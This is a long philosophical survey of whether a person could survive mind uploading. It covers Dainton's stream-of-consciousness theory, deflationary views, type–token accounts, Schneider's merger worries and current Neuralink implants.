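Suppose Dave stays awake and listens to the violin for a few hours while surgeons replace his neurons with chips that support experience equally well. When a small group of chips takes over, the chips and the remaining neurons together produce his next moment of hearing the music, which flows from the moment before. By the end no neurons are left, but his stream of consciousness has never stopped, so Dave survives. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Dainton as saying that a person whose experiential capacities remain unchanged survives even if the brain becomes "a lump of silicates". The processing could also move to a computer in another city. According to Prospect, Dainton thinks a stream might flow from a brain into a computer if the right kind of "bridge" connected them.

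If technicians freeze Dave's brain, slice it, and start the upload the following day, only dead tissue and then a file exist in between. Neither can have experiences, so no stream of consciousness runs from Dave to the upload, and Dave dies.

On Dainton's view, Dave would not survive even if the upload started at the instant his brain stopped. Its first experience might be exactly like the one Dave was about to have, but his stream of consciousness would not flow into it. This is clearer when the scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, because his stream continues in BioDave while DigiDave's begins separately in the computer. BioDave's headache and DigiDave's view of a virtual garden are never parts of one experience. Killing BioDave would end his stream without diverting it into DigiDave's. Dainton can therefore say that DigiDave was never Dave, whether or not BioDave lives, and he avoids the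 closest-continuer theorist's problem of making survival depend on whether a rival exists.

Instant replacement is also fatal, because the old and new parts never produce experience together, although the person who woke up would still report an unbroken stream of consciousness.

Gradual uploading under anesthesia requires the extension to capacities. Dave feels nothing during the hour-long operation, but the drug only prevents his brain from using its capacity for experience. Without the drug, each partly artificial brain would have been conscious, and its experience would have flowed into the next one's. Dave therefore survives, provided the surgeons keep his brain capable of producing consciousness. If they shut it down completely, exchanged the parts and then restarted it, this capacity would have lapsed and the person who woke up might be someone new, although Dave's family would notice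 no difference between the two operations.

Dainton's view is harder to apply when a stream divides. If engineers gradually upload Dave to computers in both Siena and Washington and then cut the connection, each computer has a stream that continues his. Dainton argues in the 2015 article that a single subject could have several streams at once, which suggests that there might still be one Dave, in two places and unaware of half his own experience. Parfit's doubts about calling a divided patient one person apply here too.

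### Duncan's argument from a single thought

Dainton's case relies on what we can imagine surviving. Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, looks for firmer evidence. When you think "2 + 2 = 4", you can be certain that you are the one thinking it. Even a thought this short takes at least a few milliseconds, so you can be certain that you have existed for that long. You can be just as certain that you persist from each moment of unimpaired experience to the next. Since identity carries over from step to step, Duncan concludes that a person lasts at least as long as an unbroken stream of consciousness.

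Dainton uses this against the rival theories. Suppose that while you are in the middle of a thought, aliens painlessly destroy all of your body except the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, which they keep working. You finish the thought, so you still exist, although a cerebrum is not a human animal. Or suppose that a neuroscientist erases your memories while you think. Again you finish the thought, so you can survive without them.

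Duncan warns that treating either of two criteria as enough for survival, such as the same stream or the same memories, can lead to contradictions. In the harmless scan, for example, Dave's stream continues in BioDave and his memories continue in DigiDave, so Dave would be identical to both men, and they would have to be identical to each other.

The weak point of Duncan's argument is its claim to certainty. If a machine created someone halfway through the thought, with an apparent memory of having begun it, that person would feel just as sure of having thought the whole of it. Duncan says there is no difference between thinking something so simple and seeming to think it. This is plausible for what is in a person's mind now, but less so for the beginning of a thought, which is already over. His argument may show how hard it is to doubt that we last through an experience, but it does not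 rule out that we are wrong.

Duncan also suggests that experience can flow from one brain to its successor only if the parts they share would be enough for consciousness by themselves. Each of Dave's monthly operations leaves 99 percent of the previous brain in place, which is presumably enough. Instant replacement leaves no shared parts, so under this rule experience cannot flow to the new brain.

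The rule allows the brain to be replaced quickly. Suppose that surgeons replace the left half of a brain with silicon and, a moment later, the right half. The original brain and the half-silicon brain share the biological right half, and people can be conscious with half a brain. The half-silicon brain and the all-silicon brain share the silicon left half, which is also enough if silicon can support consciousness. In that case, the patient would survive the two quick steps but would not survive having the whole brain replaced at once. Duncan takes no position on whether silicon can support consciousness, because he thinks nobody knows what consciousness requires.

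### Fast replacement during unconsciousness

Critics have argued that a continuous capacity for consciousness is neither sufficient nor necessary for survival. They argue against sufficiency by comparing what people think about operations on conscious and unconscious patients.

Suppose that surgeons replace all the neurons responsible for a woman's consciousness, one by one, in ten seconds. If she is eating chocolate and the taste never changes, she seems to survive. If she is under anesthesia, the operation looks disturbingly like one in which the surgeons remove the tissue and insert a copy ten seconds later. Dainton thinks she would survive the gradual replacement under anesthesia but die if the tissue were removed before the copy was inserted. Yet the only difference between the two operations is that in the first, old and new neurons could briefly have produced an experience together,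 though they never did.

It would be very odd if falling asleep during the replacement could kill her, so whether she survives should not depend on whether she is awake. Jeff McMahan also thinks that survival depends on consciousness, but he requires its physical basis to change slowly, so he must say that the woman eating chocolate ceases to exist partway through the taste. Dainton sets no minimum time, so he must accept that the ten-second operation is equally safe under anesthesia. Both conclusions are hard to accept, but the dispute matters only for fast procedures. Both philosophers would probably agree that Dave survives his eight-year replacement if the chips are conscious.

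The philosopher Peter Unger noticed a similar pattern in cases where people lose their memories or bodies. We are much more willing to say that someone survives such a loss if they are conscious while it happens. He thinks the experience distracts us, and that we should trust our judgments about the unconscious cases. A defender of Dainton could reply that we see what matters in the conscious cases and miss it in the unconscious ones. But since Dainton's argument relies heavily on what we find easy to imagine, a systematic conflict between our judgments about the two kinds of case weakens it.

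### Comas and broken brains

The objection to necessity concerns comas. Some people probably recover from comas in which damage left the brain temporarily unable to produce consciousness, however much anyone stimulated it. On a strict version of the theory, such a patient dies and a new person wakes up. Duncan accepts this, but describes how someone who disagreed could amend his view. Wiley (2019), who defends scan-and-copy, objects to theories based on an unbroken stream partly because they conflict with how people treat one another in real medical cases.

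Dainton and Bayne find the strict result highly implausible, and they allow a person to survive if the brain would regain its capacity when left to itself. Survival then depends on whether the brain can repair itself or needs someone else to repair it. Suppose a surgeon taking out a patient's tonsils gives the wrong drug, which slightly alters the brain structures that produce consciousness. On this view, the patient survives if the brain reverses the change by itself but dies if the surgeon has to give a second drug to reverse it, even though the brain ends up exactly the same and wakes at the same time in both cases.

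In his book, Dainton considers a more generous rule, on which a "defective" capacity is enough for survival if fairly minor alterations would restore it. Both tonsil patients would then survive. But there is no obvious limit to which alterations should count. Critics imagine a surgeon who dissolves the consciousness-producing part of the brain in acid, then uses an advanced machine to put every particle back in place. These alterations are not minor, yet some people will think the patient wakes up as usual.

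If the patient in this case survives, Dainton can't reject scan-and-copy merely because nothing capable of consciousness existed between the brain and the upload. The upload also consists of new matter, but so does the brain at the end of a gradual replacement. To reject scan-and-copy, he would have to say that a person can survive either a gap or a complete change of matter but not both, and his theory gives no clear reason for that.

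Dainton can reasonably insist instead that the acid is fatal. But each relaxation of the rule makes it less plausible that a continuing capacity is enough for survival. A series of partly destroyed brains, none able to feel anything, would count as a continuing subject, and it is hard to see why that should reassure someone about to upload.

### Whether a capacity is enough to be someone

Other critics think Dainton leaves too little of the person. An article in Prospect complains that a bare potential for consciousness is an austere thing to be, and questions what distinguishes one person's potential from another's. If the answer is that they belong to different brains, the theory may just restate the view that we are our brains. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that many people probably have the same range of possible experiences, so the range can't determine which of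 them has survived a night's sleep. An exact replica would also have the same range.

Dainton has an answer to the point about replicas. On his view, survival depends on whether two capacities could contribute to one stream, not on whether they are alike, and BioDave's and DigiDave's could not. This answer also distinguishes his theory from the view that we are brains, since a stream might continue through changes that a brain would not survive. But it relies on facts about what experience would have done, and he needs an account of what makes those facts true. Duncan's rule about shared parts provides one.

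The objection that Dainton's theory is too austere is harder to answer. In *Persistence Without Personhood*, Gottlieb (2021) argues that phenomenal continuity is not sufficient for surviving as the same person, because a subject of experience need not be a person. An upload that kept Dave's stream but lost his memories, plans and affections might be Dave on Dainton's theory, yet few people would pay for the procedure. A good gradual upload is supposed to preserve all of these, so the objection does not count against gradual uploading. It does suggest that Dainton has described only the minimum that survival requires, and that people want more from it.

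### Chalmers and Edenic survival

Chalmers also treats continuity of consciousness as the best guide to survival, but Dainton thinks this conflicts with Chalmers' sympathy for both the further-fact view and deflationary views. Dainton argues that if an unbroken stream of consciousness guarantees survival, there is no further fact about survival and no reason to take a deflationary view of it.

Chalmers first replies that his further fact goes beyond the facts at each separate moment, and that continuity over time is not a fact of that kind. His original article said that no question about survival remains open once we know about continuity. He is now less sure, because continuity could be the best available guide to survival without being infallible. Perhaps one immaterial self could replace another in a stream of consciousness without any change in the experience.

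Chalmers introduces "q-continuity" because it may seem that a stream must by definition have one owner. He models the term on Parfit's q-memory, which is like a memory except that it might derive from another person's experience. Q-continuity is the flow of one experience into the next, described without assuming that one subject has both. This leaves open whether the subject at the end is the one who was there at the beginning.

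Chalmers thinks sleep leaves even more room for doubt. On Dainton's test, Dave wakes up as himself because a single stream would have linked evening to morning if he had remained conscious. Chalmers points out that the interruption itself might result in two subjects, even if there would have been only one had the stream continued. What would have happened if Dave had stayed conscious may therefore not settle whether he survives sleep. Chalmers adds that Dainton has thought more about the question and may be right.

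He calls the deep kind of survival "Edenic". Eden is the world exactly as our experience and intuitions present it. An apple in Eden would have a simple, primitive redness on its skin, not just a surface that reflects certain wavelengths. A person's survival in Eden would be equally primitive. It would be a basic fact that the woman who wakes up is the one who went to sleep, not a fact made up of facts about memory, causes or experience. Continuity might reliably accompany survival, perhaps because of a law of nature, but survival would not consist in it. From this perspective, Dainton's theory is already somewhat deflationary, because it leaves no gap between the flow of experience and survival.

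The difference affects whether someone could survive being copied. If survival is Edenic, Chalmers can at least conceive of Dave waking up after a destructive scan. He is far from sure that the laws of nature allow it, and suspects that neither philosophy nor science could easily find out. He still thinks gradual uploading would be at least as safe as destructive uploading, and quite possibly safer. He is a little skeptical that Edenic survival exists, and if it doesn't, continuity can still be the relation that people care about most. His views are consistent, but they imply that an unbroken stream of consciousness, the strongest assurance he can offer someone about to upload, does not guarantee survival.

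### Lives in simulated worlds

According to Awret, much of Dainton's symposium article concerns the possibility that we already live in a virtual world, which Dainton thinks may be more likely than it seems. He worries that superintelligent machines could create virtual lives for entertainment or scientific experiments, with no scruples about the people who live them. Some people would gladly upload themselves into such worlds, and if their streams of consciousness went with them, any suffering that followed would be their own. They might also lose touch with real things. Chalmers holds that the tables and chairs of a simulated universe are real objects that ultimately consist of computation. Dainton objects that a real table needs real space, which a simulation has only if its underlying processes are arranged in space in the right way. Chalmers considers this the best objection to his view,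 but replies that modern physics already gives us reason to doubt our intuitive picture of space. If space is whatever plays the right role in science and in producing our experience, a simulated world can have it too.

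## Whether survival requires being the same individual

Weber, Dainton, and Schneider and Corabi disagree about which procedures a person could survive, but they all require that one individual start out in a brain and end up in a computer. Some philosophers reject this requirement. Deflationists think nobody survives in the deep sense even in ordinary life, so uploading cannot take such survival away. Others compare a person to a novel, which can exist in many copies and outlast any of them.

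### Blackmore's short-lived selves

Chalmers suggested a pessimist could sum up the deflationary view by saying that people never survive from one moment to the next. Blackmore agrees that they never do, and finds the thought liberating. She thinks a self exists only while a brain is constructing one, and that a distraction is often enough to end it. After stopping partway through her article to look out of the window, she thanks the previous self for what it wrote and another for the coffee on the desk. There may be long gaps with no self, or several selves at once. Each new self finds itself with the memories, habits and skills of the same body, so it assumes it was there for the events it remembers.

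Blackmore argues that it makes sense to plan for tomorrow's self even if that self will be someone else. She cares now about her present projects, and preparation makes a later self more likely to finish them. Acting kindly today also encourages habits that will help the people she cares about. Finally, out of ordinary goodwill, she would rather not leave a pile of washing-up for someone with a headache, even if that person won't be her.

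She says much the same about uploads. If a machine can construct selves as a brain does, life in the machine will seem much as it does now, and some selves might be spread across a network of machines. None of them will be her, so she thinks it is more important to ask whether they will be happy.

These are good reasons to treat uploads well, but they give someone little reason to become one. An upload could finish Blackmore's projects, but a capable colleague might too, and goodwill toward everyone is no reason to spend a fortune on one's own upload instead of helping strangers. Her claim that selves end so easily is also stronger than a deflationist needs. Dainton could reply that her experience continued without a break while she looked out of the window. A deflationist can accept this and still deny that unbroken experience amounts to survival in any deep sense.

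### Moderate and extreme deflation

Even if there is no Edenic survival, the primitive kind that does not consist in memory, causation or anything else, many relations still connect a person to someone who wakes up tomorrow. Chalmers distinguishes two views of how much these relations matter. Moderate deflationists, such as Parfit, think that they give people some reason to care about the later person. Extreme deflationists think that no relation gives a reason for the special concern people feel for their own future. They think people just care about some relations more than others. Chalmers says that Blackmore puts the extreme view well, and that two other contributors to the symposium, the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the AI researcher Drew McDermott, appear to hold versions of it.

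Chalmers finds the extreme view more counterintuitive but also more consistent. He thinks people ordinarily care about memory and continuity because they see them as signs that the same self is still there. If no such self exists, the signs lose most of their importance, and moderate deflationists have no good explanation of why people should keep caring about them in the same way. He suspects that Dainton's attempt to reduce survival to a kind of continuity has the same problem.

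The philosopher Ernest Sosa has argued that this sort of reasoning is backwards. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Ralph Weir describes Sosa's example of someone who values cubes but does not care about solids with six square faces. When this person learns that cubes are such solids, the sensible response is to start valuing the solids rather than to stop valuing cubes. Similarly, someone who learns that survival is only psychological continuity should start valuing continuity.

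Weir replies with another example. If you value amethyst because you believe it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learn that it is ordinary violet quartz, it would be reasonable to value it less. The amethyst seems the better comparison for anyone who fears a destructive scan because they want to know whether they will wake up. Telling them that their memories will continue in a computer does not answer that question, and if it has no deep answer, they have lost their reason for caring so much about the memories.

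Chalmers admits that he cannot give up special concern for his own future, whether or not it is rational. He expects this concern to keep playing a role in people's lives, like other desires that have no reasons behind them. He concludes that if people come to care about their future uploaded selves much as they now care about their future biological selves, uploading will be on a par with ordinary survival. A moderate deflationist could still rank uploading slightly below a night's sleep, because sleep also preserves the brain.

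On the extreme deflationary view, uploading is as good as ordinary survival only because ordinary survival amounts to less than people usually assume. The view also makes this result depend on what people happen to feel, so it removes an objection to uploading without giving an argument for it. Someone who feels no concern for their upload makes no mistake by refusing the procedure, and someone who cared as much about a stranger's future as others do about their upload's would have just as much reason to care.

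Parfit's view also makes death less terrible, which weakens the usual motive for uploading. He described his own death as the fact that, after a certain time, no experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones. Weir notes that advertisements for a digital afterlife rely on a much darker view of death. Weir also considers Mark Johnston's compromise, that identity matters in ordinary life but people may reasonably extend their self-concern to others in bizarre cases such as fission. He replies that advocates of uploading cannot set bizarre cases aside, because they are recommending them.

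### Walker's distinction between types and tokens

Someone who does want to live on has another way to reject the requirement of remaining a single individual. Wiley, in defending branching identity, treats a person as a type, like a word, and each brain or computer as a token, like one printing of that word. Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that people have both type and token identity. On his view, a token of a person lasts only as long as a particular body, while the type lasts as long as something embodies the person's psychology. If a scanner destroyed Walker's brain and a thousand robots woke up with his memories, the original token would be gone and the type would have a thousand new tokens.

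This is Walker's answer to the objection that the thousand robots cannot all be him because they are not identical to one another. Two copies of *Hamlet* are not identical either, but their buyers read the same play. The distinction also explains why BioDave seems to have a better claim than DigiDave to be Dave after a harmless scan. BioDave is the same type and token as Dave, while DigiDave is only the same type.

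Walker argues that the type can matter more. Suppose aliens who can see the future tell you that tonight you will have a stroke that destroys many of your memories and damages your intelligence. They cannot prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, provided that only one of the two bodies survives. Most people Walker asked would choose the replica. He stipulates that the choice is purely selfish and that you would rather live with the damage than die, to rule out concern for family or a wish to avoid disability as explanations. He thinks the best explanation is that people expect to survive as the replica.

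The stipulation may be hard to follow, because people asked about a stroke naturally think of their families and their work. Olson's kidnapping case is a cleaner test. Most people would rather the kidnappers tortured the upload than them, although both are tokens of the same type. Walker's account can allow for this, since he agrees that losing a token is a real loss. But if people's fear of pain depends on which token will suffer, a pessimist will say that the token is what people mean by "me" and that the type is more like a legacy.

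Walker also argues on practical grounds that replicas should count as the same person. If the law treated every replica as someone new, a murderer who expected to survive as his replica could commit the crime, step into a replicator and come out legally innocent. This is a good reason for courts to hold replicas responsible, but it is weak evidence that the murderer survived, because a court could adopt the rule for public safety whether or not he had.

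### Goldwater's argument that only abstract minds could upload

Mandik makes a similar comparison in his paper with Schneider. An author emails a novel to a publisher, who prints thousands of copies, and there is still only one story. If minds are abstract in the way stories are, uploading someone with a harmless scan leaves one mind with two embodiments. Mandik supports this by pointing out how much of mental life is abstract. A person can want a sloop without wanting any particular sloop, and seeing a red patch on Tuesday can be exactly like seeing one on Monday.

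These examples show that the same desire or kind of experience can occur more than once, but not that the same mind can. Two sailors can both want a sloop, and Chalmers and his perfect twin would share every kind of experience, but each pair would still be two people.

Goldwater compares uploading to faxing and argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract. A material object is in one place at a time, so sending information about it can at most produce a duplicate elsewhere, whereas an abstract object can be fully present in every copy.

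This conflicts with most theories of personal identity, including some that seem to allow uploading. Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the prince's memories with it. Goldwater compares this to mailing a letter, because the memories travel with the thing that holds them. A brain transplant works the same way. Uploading sends only the memories' content, so a theory on which people go wherever their brain or soul goes does not imply that they can go where a file goes.

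Chalmers seems to treat people as concrete things, and Goldwater holds that this makes Chalmers's argument from surviving gradual uploading to surviving instant uploading unsound. Goldwater objects that the two procedures have little in common except the name. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit until none of the original is left may preserve the sheet, but it does not fax the sheet to anyone. In the same way, putting chips into Dave's head gives him new parts without sending him anywhere, however quickly it is done.

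Goldwater is right that replacing a brain inside the skull, at any speed, does not show that a person could survive as a scan running somewhere else. Showing that requires a further argument, such as Wiley and Koene's that distance is irrelevant. But his objection is weaker if "instant uploading" means swapping in all the chips at once, because slow and instant replacement then differ only in speed. His contrast between replacing a brain in place and running a scan elsewhere is also less clear for nanotransfer by radio, which both replaces parts and sends information to a distant machine.

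### Whether a mind is a program or a running instance

Schneider denies that minds are abstract. As Schneider and Mandik report her argument, a program, like an equation, has no location, causes nothing and never changes. But minds exist in time, as anyone can tell by introspection, and thoughts have effects. So a mind cannot be a program. At most it is an instance of one, a concrete physical thing that runs in a particular place.

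A defender of abstract minds might reply, Goldwater suggests, that a composer can revise a symphony itself, not just one performance of it. Being abstract also need not prevent people from doing things. Someone who believes they are an immaterial soul still says "I can run fast", although strictly their body does the running, and an abstract person could speak in the same indirect way about what their bodies do.

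The reply about change faces a problem once there are two copies. Suppose BioDave learns Italian after the scan and DigiDave does not. If this changes the one abstract Dave, then Dave both knows Italian and doesn't. If it changes only BioDave, then learning happens to the instance, and so presumably do pain, boredom and everything else people hope for or fear. Weir raises a general version of this problem. The two later people will differ in some respect, and a single particular thing cannot differ from itself, so anyone who says that both are Dave must either abandon that principle or treat people as universals, which many things can share.

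If Schneider is right, the upload is a running instance, and the same question about survival arises whenever its owners replace its hardware. Suppose they pause DigiDave, copy the contents of the computer's memory to a second machine, start the program there and erase the original. Chalmers, who thinks that databases clearly can move in this way, could say that DigiDave has moved. By Goldwater's reasoning about faxes, the owners have made a new instance and destroyed the old one. They could also have started the saved state on two machines, and the two instances would then have been as distinct as BioDave and DigiDave.

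An instance more plausibly moves to a second machine if that machine takes over a small part of the work at a time while staying in constant contact with the first. One system would then run across both machines before leaving the old one. This is gradual replacement again, and people who think Dave survives it in his brain have the same reason to think DigiDave survives it in a computer.

Whether people are types or tokens affects what uploading could offer. Walker describes a future in which a piano falls on your robot body and someone loads a backup into a new one. He thinks such virtual immortality, along with greatly enhanced senses and intelligence, could make it rational to sacrifice the original token. The accident is a small inconvenience if people are types, but if they are tokens, it kills the upload, and loading the backup creates a new one with the old one's memories up to the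 last save.

### Gäb's minimal self

In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) holds that even a perfect match of memories and character would leave out what he cares about, which is whether the later experiences will be his. He imagines a cable that makes your brain mirror his, so that all your thoughts replicate his. When he sees a flower in a vase, you see it too and feel exactly what he feels, but each experience still belongs to the person having it. He calls this feature of an experience its "mineness", and the point of view to which a person's experiences belong the minimal self.

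Gäb argues that the minimal self is not a particular person, body or mind. Following Thomas Nagel, he says that "I am Sebastian" is more like "I am the vice president of this club" than a statement of identity. He can imagine having been a Polynesian fisherman in the eighteenth century, with a different body and different thoughts. He knows that some experiences are his but not what makes them his, just as people could talk about gold before they knew what gold was.

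If Gäb is right, both views on which survival doesn't require being the same individual fail. A person's type can survive in a computer without that person having any of its later experiences. Extreme deflationists are also wrong to say that nothing deep is at stake, because on his view the upload's experiences either will or will not be that person's, even if nobody can find out which. Predicting which would require a theory of how a self arises from physical, mental or other facts, and Gäb says none exists. He calls uploading a shot in the dark, though he thinks a dying person should probably try it.

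Michael Hauskeller questioned the assumptions behind uploading in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012). According to *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, he suggested that different selves might "read" the same mind, as different readers read one book. The post expresses doubt that two people could ever have identical mental content, and warns against treating the limits of our imagination as limits on the world. But it accepts his general point that having the same content need not make someone the same self.

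The cable example does not refute someone like Mandik, who could say that the two linked brains embody one mind while their thoughts match. Imagining life as a fisherman also does not show that Gäb could have been one, since people can imagine impossible things. But his description of what people want to know before a scan seems accurate, and Chalmers' reason for preferring extreme deflation partly supports him. Gäb and Chalmers both think that memory and continuity are not what people ultimately care about, but they disagree about whether there is anything further to care about.

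Gäb does not know how his minimal self lasts from one day to the next, but he says he knows that it does, because he keeps experiencing the mineness of his experiences. This is the weakest part of his case. Each of Blackmore's short-lived selves would also feel that its experiences were its own, and would remember earlier ones that had felt the same. So would DigiDave after being uploaded. Nobody can directly compare yesterday's mineness with today's to check that they belong to the same self, so the feeling cannot show that Gäb's self has lasted from one day to the next.

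## Uploading as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent AI

Gäb thinks a dying person should probably try uploading. Chalmers gives a reason that also applies to healthy people, who may need to upload if they want a full place in a world of superintelligent machines. For this purpose, uploading must keep the person alive, the upload must be able to become far more intelligent, and the technology must arrive early enough to help.

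### Four options after a singularity

Chalmers sees four options for humans once machines far surpass them: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Nobody acting in their own interest would choose extinction. In isolation, humans would have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one of the two groups lived in a virtual world. Chalmers thinks many people would dislike this, since it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, humans would share a world with the machines but rank below them. He suspects this would not work, because the machines would think so much faster, and he fears it would make human lives less significant. Inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

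The remaining option is integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. They could enhance their brains directly, or emulate their brains on computers and enhance the emulations. Chalmers thinks either route would probably end with people giving up the biological brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can perform billions of steps. Someone could add fast electronics to a brain, but any thought that still passed through the neurons would be limited by their speed.

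His case against inferiority is fairly thin. People still enjoy chess although no human can beat a good program, and a life can matter to the person living it even if someone else is more capable. Integration would also do nothing for people who refused to upload, who would then be inferior to the uploads as well as to the machines. But anyone who does want to be a peer of superintelligent systems has to rely on four assumptions:

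1. Artificial parts can support consciousness.
2. A person can survive the move out of the brain.
3. The person can also survive being greatly enhanced, and will still be conscious afterward.
4. The technology will be available in time.

Chalmers' arguments from gradual replacement support the first two. They do not establish the third, because they depend on each new part doing exactly what the old one did, whereas enhancement is meant to improve on what the old part did.

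### Surviving enhancement

The mildest enhancement would be to run an upload faster. In reply to Drew McDermott, who doubted that superintelligence was possible, Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so an upload would need to run at least 158 million times as fast as a brain to match it. At that speed, the upload's parts would still affect one another in the same pattern, so Chalmers' thesis of organizational invariance suggests that its experience would be the same, only faster.

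Chalmers also considers a more drastic change, in which someone ends up with a wholly different cognitive architecture, perhaps with new kinds of memory and attention or ways of reasoning that no human brain uses. He thinks the case for survival is clearest if the change is gradual. If engineers overhaul his mind one component at a time, and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before, he finds it reasonable to hold that he would survive.

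This resembles the argument about Dave's gradual replacement but lacks its best defense, which is that Dave's memories and character never weaken. In an enhancement, the differences add up. Someone who keeps 99 percent of their outlook at each step could have almost none of it left after several hundred steps.

On Parfit's distinction between continuity and connectedness, the first stage could be continuous with the last even if no direct links between them remained. A mild version of this happens in ordinary life, since old people may remember little of early childhood and want none of the same things, yet nobody thinks the child died. So Chalmers' claim is plausible as a claim about who exists at the end, but it is less clear that the person at the beginning has much reason to look forward to the result.

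Chalmers defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose that someone enhanced a mouse by small steps until it had a human mind, with each stage remembering the one before. A theory based on continuity might imply that the mouse had survived, even though hardly anything it cared about would still matter to the resulting mind. A human who became superintelligent in this way might keep more, since people can plan what they want to become and ask engineers to preserve certain memories and affections. But preserving those things would limit how different the new mind could be.

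Enhancement also reopens the question of consciousness. The fading qualia argument concerns systems organized like a conscious brain. A system that engineers have redesigned may no longer have the same organization as any being we know to be conscious, in which case organizational invariance doesn't imply anything about what it experiences. Chalmers could say that a richer mind would probably have richer experience, which is a reasonable guess for a functionalist but needs a separate argument.

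### Merger proposals and present brain implants

Some technologists want to keep up with AI by merging with it. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) says Kurzweil and Elon Musk talk about using brain chips to make humans more intelligent, not just to treat disorders.

Kurzweil sees little danger in a change of material because he thinks of himself as a pattern. In an extract from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, published in Nautilus, Schneider quotes him comparing himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water is always changing, but the pattern can last for years. He says that neurons replace all their molecules within a month. Evidence from mice suggests that this is a slight exaggeration.

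Musk has said people can avoid becoming obsolete through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". His company Neuralink, founded in 2016, develops devices that connect the brain to computers. In June 2026, he reportedly spoke of "superhuman cybernetic abilities", along with restoring speech, sight and the ability to walk (The News International, *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities*, 2026).

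Neuralink's current devices do much less than that. The journalist Ashlee Vance describes the company's first implant in *The Merge*. Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the neck down in an accident, received it in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and a device about the size of a quarter sends the signals wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking about where it should go. He can play chess, browse the web and send messages without the stick he used to hold in his mouth.

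Arbaugh's implant lets him operate a computer, but if he opens a chatbot he still has to read its answers on a screen. Vance's claim that Arbaugh has AI fused into his brain, while other people reach it through chat windows, overstates what the implant does.

In January 2026, Reuters reported that Neuralink had 21 people enrolled in trials worldwide. The company's *Clinical Trials* page lists two active studies, both for patients. One tests whether people with spinal cord injuries or the nerve disease ALS can control a computer and a robotic arm by thought, and the other tests whether words can be decoded from the brain activity of people with severe speech impairments. A planned third trial aims to restore some vision. None of these trials is meant to make a healthy person more intelligent.

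These implants also differ in kind from Dave's chips, because they add a connection to a working brain, while his chips replace neurons that surgeons have removed. If Arbaugh's implant fails, he loses control of the cursor but can still think, whereas Dave could not think at all if all his chips failed after the hundredth operation. The artificial hippocampus that Theodore Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California has worked on comes closer to Dave's case. This experimental device is meant to help people with severe memory impairments form new memories. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, cite it as an example of a treatment that could later become an enhancement.

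Adding a device might even help someone remain the same person, if survival depends on psychological links. Turner and Schneider suggest that phones and similar aids can strengthen these links by bringing back memories people would otherwise lose. They are less sure about the narrative view, on which a person also needs a story that ties their life together. A wearable camera can take pictures all day, and software can arrange them into such a story. The wearer may then do less to make sense of their own life, and on some versions of the narrative view, doing so is part of what makes someone a person.

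### Schneider's argument that a merger could end the person

Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. Its products include the mathematical ability of a savant and the meditative states of a Zen master. The most ambitious, called Merge, gradually enhances all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. Whether anyone should buy it depends on what a person is. If people are their brains, Merge kills its customers. If people are souls, customers need a reason to think their souls would move to the cloud too. If survival depends on memory and personality, Merge might be safe, but only if it doesn't change these too drastically. If there is no self, no one survives with or without Merge, so customers can decide on other grounds.

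Schneider also describes a slower route. Someone buys a chip to improve their working memory, years later adds another that connects them to the internet, and keeps adding more. She asks at what point they would stop being themselves. In an article for the *Financial Times*, which Futurism reported on, she answered that there "will be a point at which you end your life".

Chalmers would ask which chip is fatal, as he does about Dave's neurons, and Schneider does not say. A reviewer of her book *Artificial You* in *The Philosophers' Magazine* finds a similar gap. In the book, she considers adding to Kurzweil's view the requirement that a person keep a continuous path through space and time as well as their pattern. The reviewer objects that this gives no principled line between uploading, which people would not survive, and minor gradual enhancements, which they presumably would.

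A process can be fatal even if nobody can say which step was the fatal one, so the lack of an exact point is not a strong objection to Schneider. The larger difficulty is that her conclusion depends on the view that people are their brains, or on something close to it. In another Nautilus article, she says that an upload would not be conscious and would not be you. Turner and Schneider take a more cautious position they call "metaphysical humility". Philosophers disagree so deeply about personal identity that nobody can promise customers they will survive Merge or prove that they won't. This uncertainty is enough to cast doubt on merging as a way to preserve oneself, because a person who merges to avoid being left behind gains nothing if the enhanced mind belongs to someone else.

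Turner and Schneider recommend that AI components work alongside intact brain tissue instead of replacing it. They would extend the life of the brain itself with biological treatments. They warn that even then, a person might not survive additions that changed them too much.

If Chalmers is right about the limits of the biological brain, this course, though safer if people are their brains, will not keep anyone level with superintelligent machines. A person could have a very fast AI connected to their brain and still need a second to understand each of its suggestions. They could let the AI act without waiting for them, but then it would be doing most of the thinking. Whether that would make the person superintelligent depends on whether the AI has become part of their mind, and connecting it to their brain is not enough to make it so.

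In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider adds that if chips cannot support consciousness, consciousness may limit how far people can enhance themselves, because they would have to keep whatever tissue produces their experience. AI systems would have no such restriction, so the most intelligent beings on Earth might have no experience at all.

### Whether uploading could arrive in time

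Greenfield objects that neurons constantly adapt. Even if Chalmers is right that this is no obstacle to uploading in principle, it affects when uploading might happen. Chalmers grants that simulating this adaptation may be unrealistic in the near term but expects it to be possible within centuries, which may be too late for someone who hopes to keep pace with AI.

The extra detail matters for both main kinds of uploading. A scan of a frozen brain might show how strong each connection was when the brain was preserved, but not how it would have changed with experience. An upload without the right rules for such changes might remember its old life but be unable to form new memories. In gradual uploading, a device that records a neuron for a few hours captures how it behaves now, but may not capture how it would adapt to events next year.

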